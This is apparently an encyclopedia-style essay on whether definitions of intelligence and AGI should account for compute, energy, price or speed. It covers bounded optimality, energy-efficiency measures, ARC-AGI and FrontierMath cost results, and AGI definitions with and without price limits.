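Their solution was to stop judging individual actions and calculations and to compare whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment:

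l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the value of the outcome when M runs program l in E. "Argmax" means the program with the highest value. Because the machine is fixed, its speed and memory limit what every program can achieve, so the formula needs no separate term for resources.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with an automated mail sorter. In an invented example, a parcel arrives every second and the machine can run either of two programs. One reads the whole address, takes two seconds and is right 99% of the time. It can handle only half the parcels, so it sorts 49.5% of all parcels correctly. The other reads only the postcode, takes half a second and is right 90% of the time, so it sorts 90% correctly. The second program is better on this machine, but the first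 would be better on a machine twice as fast, because it could keep up.

Limits can also change which strategy is best, an effect that a theory of rational behaviour can't account for if it ignores resources. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only stable outcome is betrayal. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that nearly complete cooperation becomes stable if the players have limited memory.

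Bounded optimality turns p4wnc6's complaint about Watson into the precise question of whether a different program could have done better on the same machine under the same three-second limit. However, no one knows the best possible program for a machine that large, and Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for a simple class of machines.

They also defined a weaker standard, similar to the way computer scientists compare algorithms. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. A program that needs a thousand times as much computation as the best one can therefore pass, but it fails if that multiple keeps growing as the problems get harder. Aaronson drew the same distinction between constant factors and exponential growth.

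Neither standard measures how intelligent a machine is. A simple thermostat may run the best program its circuit allows, while a much more capable robot runs a mediocre one for its hardware. Bounded optimality measures how well a designer has used the available hardware, which is useful for research but doesn't show which of the two machines is more intelligent.

### Scarcity as the essence

In 1995, Pei Wang, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, defined intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources".

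Wang's definition refers to "insufficient" knowledge and resources, which is a stronger condition than "limited" ones. A pocket calculator has limited memory, but it has everything it needs to multiply eight-digit numbers. A doctor who must treat an unfamiliar illness before the test results arrive has too little knowledge and time. Under Wang's definition, only the doctor's work requires intelligence.

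This definition excludes several of the machines discussed above. Block's table already has a reply for every conversation, so it does not need to adapt. AIXI has to learn about its environment but never runs short of computation. Deep Blue did run short, since it could not search to the end of most games, but Legg and Hutter note that it would have been useless under new rules without a lot of human help.

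The definition gives a reason to connect resources with intelligence, which p4wnc6's post did not. An agent that could try every possibility would not need good judgment about which to try. But the definition doesn't favour machines that use little power. A data centre working on problems too big for it to try every possibility is short of resources in the same sense as a brain.

Legg and Hutter disagree with making limited resources a condition of intelligence. They quote Wang's definition and three others that mention limits, and suggest that the mention may be merely superfluous in those three. They consider Wang's definition wrong because, under it, a machine would stop counting as intelligent once it had enough resources to solve every problem.

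One can answer that no machine will ever have enough resources for every problem, because there is always a harder one. This makes the definition safe in practice, much as the Turing test is safe from Block's lookup table because the table would not fit in the universe.

Wang's definition gives a strange result for individual tasks. Suppose a program solves a puzzle by learning which guesses tend to work, and a faster computer then lets it check every possibility. Its answers improve, but by this definition solving the puzzle no longer shows intelligence. The definition is therefore better suited to explaining why thinking is useful than to measuring progress.

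Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, also treats intelligence as a property of physical agents with finite memory, computation and energy, rather than as an abstract algorithm. One of Li's two reasons why such agents need general concepts is that an agent almost never receives exactly the same image twice. If it treated every image as unique, it could never learn what usually follows from what, so it has to group similar images together.

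Li's other argument is about energy. Because of Landauer's limit, an agent's power restricts how much information it can process. Li concludes that to stay within this limit, an agent must represent the world in discrete symbols that it can combine, as in language. But 20 W allows nearly 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, about 700 million times the number of bits in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's entire memory. A limit that loose is very unlikely to be why people think in symbols. The argument about repeated images is much stronger, but it depends on limited experience rather than limited energy.

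### Watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier returns to a ratio and puts electrical power in it. The measure is

Φ = P / I

where P is power and I is a weighted total of an agent's scores on a chosen set of tasks. A lower value is better. The score replaces Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments, which nobody can compute, with a finite list of tasks.

Perrier then derives a minimum for Φ in three steps:

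1. If a program has to perform at least N irreversible bit operations in time τ, its power is P = F × N × kT ln 2 / τ. Here F is the overhead, meaning how many times the minimum energy the hardware actually uses.
2. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to these operations, so I ≤ α × N. The constant α is the most intelligence that one operation can yield.
3. Dividing the first expression by the second gives Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ).

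The result separates two ways to save energy. Engineers can reduce F by building better hardware, and programmers can increase α by making each operation more useful. This is similar to the opening section's distinction between what the hardware contributes and what the program requires.

The argument depends on the assumption in the second step. Perrier supports it by arguing that planning requires an agent to merge or overwrite memories, which cannot be undone without using energy, but admits that it is unclear how widely this approach applies. No one has measured α for a real system, so the formula does not yet give a minimum number of watts for any particular task. Perrier says that a graphics processor should have a better ratio than an ordinary processor running the same program, and that a chip modelled on neurons should have a better one still. This ranking comes from assumptions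 about the hardware, and Perrier leaves measurements to later work.

The choice of tasks can also change which system does better. The person and the machine from the first section do the same job, the person in eight hours at 150 W and the machine in five minutes at 10 kW. If the test consists of that one job, the person uses 150 watts per job and the machine uses 10,000. If the test lasts eight hours and supplies enough work, the machine completes 96 jobs at 104 watts per job and beats the person.

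Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracy per watt, which is the inverse of this kind of ratio. Their work applies the general idea but not Perrier's theory of its limits. As a definition of intelligence, Φ has the same weakness as any other ratio, because a chip that does almost nothing can score very well. It makes more sense as a measure of how much energy intelligence requires, since I does not include the energy term.

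### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures, which they say are not meant as a universal score. The first is how much an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule, and the second is how much control it can exert per joule. They measure control in bits, based on the number of different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. For example, a robot arm that can reliably put a cup in any of eight places has three bits of control.

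One worked example of learning uses two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. A model that predicts text better can also compress it into fewer bits.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed per token of test text | 3.44 | 2.98 |
| Estimated training energy | 2.9 billion J | 7.3 billion J |

The larger model encodes a billion tokens of text in about 450 million fewer bits than the smaller one. Training it took 4.4 billion more joules, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule. The limit set by Landauer's principle is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature, which is far too high to constrain current models.

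Takahashi and Hayashi estimated the energy in this example from the number of operations and an assumed hardware efficiency, rather than measuring it directly. The result also depends on how much text they chose for the test. On a trillion tokens, the same two models would save a thousand times as many bits, and the figure would rise to about 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that such numbers depend on conventions and recommend comparing systems only under identical ones.

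Poor accounting can make a ratio such as bits per joule meaningless. Suppose someone gives an agent blank memory and doesn't count the energy used to prepare it. In principle, the agent can copy information into that memory by a reversible process that uses almost no energy if it runs slowly enough, so its bits per joule can be arbitrarily high. Similarly, an energy figure for a small language model can leave out the energy used to train its teacher model.

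In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that such measures may reward an agent for storing information it doesn't need. Djordjevic defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use structure that helps a system predict and control its environment. The paper measures ability as the share of environments in which the agent succeeds, and separately measures efficiency as the useful information the agent gains per unit of energy it dissipates.

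Djordjevic tests the idea on a toy problem with two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, a second memorises every combination in a table, and a third memorises only the irrelevant bit. Energy is in units of Landauer's minimum.

| Agent | Useful bits | Energy | Useful bits per unit of energy | Share of new environments handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
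| Learns the rule | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises a table | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 stored, 0 useful | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that learns the rule is 50% more efficient than the table, as p4wnc6 would have expected, but this follows from Djordjevic's assumption that the table erases three bits per trial and the rule learner two. The last column is more informative because it shows that the rule still works when new environments contain more irrelevant bits, while the table often fails. Legg and Hutter's definition would favour the rule learner because of this difference in results, even without counting energy.

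Djordjevic's efficiency measure also cannot be a complete definition of intelligence, because a trained model that has stopped learning gains no new useful information and so has zero efficiency, however capable it is. Djordjevic accepts this and asks researchers to report ability, stored useful information and learning efficiency separately. Estimating the useful information in a real system remains an unsolved problem.

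### An imitation game with an energy meter

*Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) adds energy to the Turing test. An interrogator questions two players through an intermediary. One player must tell the truth, and the other, who may be a machine, tries to pass as the truthful one. The interrogator sees each answer and the energy the player used to produce it, measured by a device Winchell calls a psychoergometer.

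Winchell adds energy because a person and a machine can send exactly the same text. The interrogator then needs some information about how the player produced it, so the game uses energy as evidence of whether the player is a person or a machine. Winchell also wants it to help people choose the right tool for a task.

Winchell admits that the psychoergometer does not exist and is "impossible in practice". A simpler device might measure part of the energy, which Winchell suggests could support an approximate version of the game. Winchell reports no trial of either version.

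An interrogator who could measure energy use perfectly would still have to know what to count, as with Altman's comparison. One of Winchell's examples is adding 34,957 and 70,764, which takes a person about 30 seconds. By Lavista Ferres's estimate, a typical query to a large AI service uses more energy than the person's brain uses in that time, but less than the person's whole body uses. A pocket calculator would use far less energy than the person or the AI service, but that would not make it the most intelligent of the three.

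Winchell expects machines eventually to become as efficient as people at most tasks, and the meter would then no longer tell them apart. A machine that used less energy than a person could also hide this by running a heater, like the computer in the Watson thread's second room. Anyone able to separate the heater's energy from the energy used to produce the answer could identify the machine from its workings, without the meter.

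## Benchmarks that record what an answer costs

Published results for several AI tests now include the money, tokens or moves used to produce an answer, though Winchell's energy meter does not exist. The best known of these tests are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of a definition of intelligence that François Chollet proposed in 2019.

### Efficiency without joules

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging machines by their skill at one task, such as a board game. With unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill, and the result doesn't show how well the system would handle something new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving aside how he weights different tasks, the definition centres on a ratio:

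generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. *ARCLE* (2024), a paper on how to train programs to solve the puzzles, explains that a system rates as more intelligent if it handles greater difficulty with less knowledge and experience.

By Chollet's definition, a system that learns a rule from three examples is more intelligent than one that needs 100,000. A third system that also needs only three examples but draws a megawatt while learning gets the same rating as the first, because energy does not appear in the ratio. So the definition does not support a 150 W limit, although both are about efficiency. The two can even conflict, since a system may be able to learn from fewer examples by doing more computation on each.

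*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

### An ARC puzzle

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In an invented example, each first grid has several blue shapes on a black background. In the second, the largest shape is red and nothing else has changed. The solver then gets a new grid, with shapes it hasn't seen, and has to produce the whole output grid.

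People find this easy because they already know about objects, size and colour. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to this kind of knowledge, so that having read more books would give little advantage. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

The score is the share of puzzles solved, without the division by experience that the definition would require. The designers instead try to make earlier experience useless by testing systems on unfamiliar puzzles, which works less well once developers can train on similar ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of claims about AGI, adds that the test may measure aptitude for this class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

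### OpenAI's o3 at two levels of computation

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for 100 private puzzles from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1.

| | Low computation | High computation |
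|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much computation raised the score by 11.8 points. The time rose only elevenfold because computers can make many attempts at once.

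ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost more than people even at the low setting. ARC Prize nevertheless denied that the scores were merely brute force. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had gone from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and ARC Prize believed that no amount of extra computation would have got such results from GPT-4. It speculated that o3 searches among possible chains of reasoning, guided by the model's estimates of which are promising, much as AlphaZero searches among moves. It also did not consider o3 an AGI, for a reason unrelated to cost: the model still failed some very easy puzzles.

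The number of possible answers supports ARC Prize's main point. A grid of 10 by 10 squares in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so 1,024 blind guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. A cruder search can still do well, because the example pairs let a program check its guesses. With 100 ready-made operations, such as rotating the grid or recolouring a shape, a program can try all one million sequences of three and keep one that works on every example. ARC Prize reports that simple enumeration had solved up to 50% of the puzzles years earlier, far more than GPT-4o solved. A score of 50% was therefore weak evidence of intelligence, even if achieved at a low price.

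### One run, three prices

The dollar figures for o3 have changed repeatedly, even for the same computation. The low-computation run on the 400 public puzzles used 111 million tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded its cost as $6,677. In March 2025 ARC Prize began using the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the figure to $66,772. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. At that rate the run would cost about $8,900, although ARC Prize's page still lists $66,772.

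BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* describes the first revision of the estimated cost of the high-computation run, from about $3,000 per puzzle to perhaps $30,000. ARC Prize had to use other models' prices because OpenAI had not set one for the version it tested. ARC Prize explained in April 2025 that the o3 OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had tested.

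### How far the price fell

Other models soon reached similar scores at much lower cost. The 2025 figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from the news site The Decoder, and the Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| System | When | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
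|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low computation | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, high computation | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 68% | about $1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

The price of scoring about 75% fell roughly 50-fold in eleven months, and the price of scoring about 88% fell roughly 6,800-fold in a year and a half. The forum comment, written before the second revision, put o3 at $200 per puzzle, which would make the first drop 400-fold.

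Cheaper tokens can't explain all of this. At $80 per million tokens, $0.67 buys about 8,400 tokens. Even if Opus 4.8 cost only a tenth as much per token, it would have used about 84,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with o3's 57 million.

These prices weaken the charge of brute force, as Pocket Fritz did for chess. The high-computation run gained its last dozen points by making many more attempts, but the puzzles never required that much computation. As a measure of how hard the puzzles were for machines, $4,560 was too high by a factor of thousands. By mid-2026, a machine had solved a puzzle for about an eighth of what ARC Prize had paid a person.

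The lower price doesn't show that later models learned from less experience, which is the criterion in Chollet's definition. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and developers have had more time to prepare since then. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. If it hasn't, a high score may reflect a narrower skill than the test was meant to measure, even if the answer cost little.

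### A model with seven million parameters

ARC Prize also runs competitions that tightly limit what each entry can spend on computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. By the end of 2024, combining many of these cheap programs could solve 81% of one private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But the programs were built specially for the contest, so their low cost was not evidence of general ability.

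ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in 2025, uses the same format with puzzles that are harder for machines. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. General-purpose models did much worse at first, and spending more did not reliably help. ARC Prize reported in June 2025 that o3 at its high setting scored 6.5% at $0.83 per puzzle, while o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55.

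The competition's paper awards went to several unusually economical methods. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which ARC Prize describes as having about 7 million parameters, won first place. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4, a large general-purpose model, had scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.93 per puzzle.

The small model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates both repeatedly with one network, which is trained to improve the draft as it goes. Because the model reuses the same parameters at every step, it can do a lot of computation with very little memory. At 16 bits each, its parameters would take up only 14 MB.

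As with the pocket calculator, the model's small memory is evidence that it computes its answers rather than retrieving stored ones. But it only solves ARC puzzles, and it had to be trained to do so. Its results show that this kind of puzzle doesn't require a large model, but not that a 14 MB program could hold a conversation.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, comes closer to Chollet's idea. It trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, on the principle that a rule such as "the largest shape turns red" takes less space than a list of every square that changed. It scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but a system that starts with almost no experience could still rank above a language model with a much higher score if scores were divided by experience, as the definition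 requires.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures experience more directly. It replaces the static puzzles with 135 simple games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by choosing actions and seeing what changes. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 and describes how they failed. The models often detected that an action had changed something but did not infer the general rule. Sometimes they misidentified the game as another familiar one, or completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

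ARC Prize set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. If that median is 40, a machine that takes 80 actions is half as efficient as the typical successful player. The test measures this efficiency as well as whether the machine finishes.

Counting actions penalises brute force inside the game. If a game has five buttons and a level takes ten moves, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences. A program that tried them one after another might eventually finish, but its action count would be very high. Computation between moves does not add to the count, however much the program uses. ARC Prize separately records the money spent.

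### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much higher scores, with fewer tokens, when the model kept its reasoning and condensed older material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to make comparisons fair. Chollet was willing to accept a developer's own settings if the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

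In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

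| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's model used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster on the games it solved with both harnesses, so its 99.9% score did not come from using more computation. Better memory reduced computation, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. More reasoning effort was also usually associated with a lower total cost, perhaps because a model that plans badly makes more moves, and each move adds to the cost.

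TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Astra's result with the standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other models, because that harness treats every developer's model alike. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter result is fairer for comparing Astra with people. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the human standard.

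With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people. At least within a game, Astra learned from less experience than a typical successful player, though the action count does not include what it had learned in training.

Other systems soon caught up. In results up to 20 November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 was the first to reach 100% but that users still complained of faults. When several models score near 100%, cost and the number of actions distinguish them better than the score. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed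 rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems.

### Three hundred dollars per problem

On problems at the limit of what machines can do, a model's budget can determine whether it succeeds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem and has to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

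Of the five models Epoch AI tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved one for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours. At that rate, $300 would last about 20 hours, so the limit on money mattered much more than the limit on time.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

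| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional solutions all cost more than $300. Astra's score on these problems is therefore 3% under a $300 limit and 7% with larger budgets and repeated attempts. Both scores are correct, but each is incomplete if reported without its budget.

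Small changes in price would have had the same effect. If OpenAI had charged 22% more per token, the $247 solution would have exceeded the limit, and a 38% increase would have reduced Astra's score to zero, even with identical mathematics and computation. This could happen in practice, because when a model's prices are not yet public, Epoch recalculates the cost later and counts only the solutions that stay within $300, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

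The cost of a successful attempt also understates the cost of a solution. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. It made 172 attempts on the other problems, most of them in addition to the original run, and none succeeded. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. They add that developers often leave out the number of attempts and the computation used, so nobody can tell the full cost of a result.

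The $300 also pays for writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its argument was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in a form Lean could check.

By 29 October 2026, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That is far more than Astra's two, but comparing the two fairly would require knowing how much OpenAI spent and how many of its attempts failed.

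### Dollars, tokens, actions or joules?

Dollars are the easiest unit for comparing different systems, including people, and they suit someone deciding whether to use a machine or hire a person. In 2024, ARC Prize called cost a reasonable starting point but expected the industry to need a better measure. Prices can change without any change in the program, as they did for o3, and they include the developer's profit or loss. They are also a poor guide to how much the developer spent on training.

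Counting tokens removes the effect of price changes. But a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model, so the unit works best for comparing runs of the same model. Token counts can also leave out work done earlier. Agno, a company that sells software for building AI agents, gave a small Google model notes that GPT-5.6 had written about ARC-AGI-3 games. The small model's score rose from 37 to 96, while its output fell from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. It needed fewer tokens only because GPT-5.6 had already explored the games, and the count excluded that work. Agno ran this test itself, but any measure that starts counting after the notes are written would have the same omission.

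Of these units, actions are closest to Chollet's definition, because counting them measures how much experience a system needs in a new situation. The number of actions also matters in practice when mistakes can cause damage, as with a robot handling glass. But the count leaves out what the system learned beforehand and the computation between moves, so a machine could use any amount of energy to plan each move and still get a perfect score.

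Joules are the right unit for comparing machines with brains or estimating the load on an electricity grid, but an energy figure also depends on the chips used. ARC Prize comes close to comparing machines with brains this way when it estimates the energy used by the people who play its games. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. At 20 W, a player's brain uses about 3.3 Wh per game, which ARC Prize prices at 0.067 cents. It suggests that this energy cost is a closer match for an AI's cost than the player's fee is.

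That comparison mixes two units. The private set has 55 games, so Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, but that price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. The $342 should be compared with the person's fee, which makes Astra about 27 times as expensive, and energy should be compared only with energy. If just 2% of the $342 went on electricity at 20 cents per kWh, each game took about 34 kWh, some 10,000 times as much as the player's brain used. That ratio depends on the assumed 2%. Still, Astra could easily need fewer actions than people while using thousands of times as much energy.

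Operations remain the better unit for judging the program itself. Outsiders can estimate them for a model with published specifications, but OpenAI has not published the size of o3 or Astra. For the models that prompt most of the arguments, outsiders therefore have to use dollars and tokens.

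## Whether goals for AGI mention cost or speed

People who set artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal, or forecast when it will arrive, have to decide in advance whether a very expensive machine would count. They have decided differently, and few have explained why. A benchmark table, by contrast, can list a machine's cost beside its score and leave readers to decide how much the cost matters.

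### Definitions without a price

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It sets no limit on price, time or energy. "Economically valuable" describes the work rather than the system doing it. One could argue that a system doesn't outperform humans if it costs far more or takes far longer than they do, but the charter doesn't explain how to measure performance.

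Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) judges what a system can do, not the process it uses. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework rates performance, generality and autonomy separately, with levels from emerging to superhuman. None of the three measures cost. Power consumption counts as part of the process, so it can't lower a system's level. The tests could still include a time limit, because the framework describes what future tests should be like but doesn't supply them. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes measuring systems against a range of human cognitive abilities.

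An early definition of AGI, from 1997, mentioned speed. It described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Its subject was international security, where a slow answer may be useless. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, quotes the definition in a survey of the term.

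*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also includes speed, for a different reason. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and one is doing simple tasks quickly. The speed tests include reading, copying text, basic arithmetic and reacting to a signal. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, and each earned 3 of the 10 points for speed. A machine that was perfect at everything else but failed every speed test would score 90% and fall short of AGI.

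Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Those results justify including speed in a description of human minds, but they are a weaker reason to include it in a definition that covers machines, because the same program would score higher on a faster chip.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves out price by design. Its definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and it doesn't present its score as a direct predictor of automation.

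### Definitions with a price

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares predictions using a similar definition, in which machines can automate most purely cognitive work at better quality, speed and cost than people. It acknowledges that this definition only loosely fits some of the forecasters it compares.

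A newer definition allows the machine to cost more than a person. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
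2. Its inference costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The institute does not explain why it chose five. One possible reason is that a machine can work all night and in many copies, so an employer might pay more for it than for a person. The cost limit covers only inference, so a developer could spend any amount on training. A footnote to the same article gives a shorter definition without the limit.

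Some definitions include price indirectly. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company would compare the cost of the AI with the engineers' salaries, but the milestone doesn't depend on any particular ratio.

The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, describes an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that added a financial test to OpenAI's definition of AGI, requiring the systems to also generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. A machine that cost more to run than customers would pay could not pass. But the test measures business success more than the machine itself, because a brilliant machine that was cheap to run could not pass either if competition kept its price low.

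### A machine at ten times the wage

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a machine qualifies if it does every kind of work better than the best professionals and as quickly as they do, but costs ten times their wages.

| Definition | Limit on price | Condition on speed | Is the machine an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | None | None | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | None | None | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None | A tenth of the score | Yes |
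| Forecasting Research Institute | Five times human labour | None | No |
| AI Impacts | Below human labour | None | No |
| FutureSearch | Below human labour | Faster than people | No |

A price limit is open to the same objection as p4wnc6's power limit. If the price of computing halved, a machine that had been too expensive could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition without any change to the machine. A price limit also depends on local wages. A machine that costs $100 an hour meets a limit of five times an accountant's pay where accountants earn $40 an hour, but not where they earn $10.

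These are good reasons not to treat price as part of intelligence. They matter less if the purpose is to forecast what employers will do, because employers respond to prices and wages. The institute's references to commercial availability and economically useful tasks suggest that its purpose was to make such a forecast.

None of the definitions in the table limits energy, and a price limit is a very loose substitute. Suppose a professional costs $60 an hour, so the machine may cost $300 an hour. If a tenth of that pays for electricity at 20 cents per kWh, the machine can draw 150 kW. That is a thousand times the 150 W that p4wnc6 allowed, so a machine could meet a definition with a cost clause while drawing nearly as much power as Watson.

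The median expert in the institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) expects it in 2047. The panel judged both conditions together, so these dates don't show how much of the wait is due to cost.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

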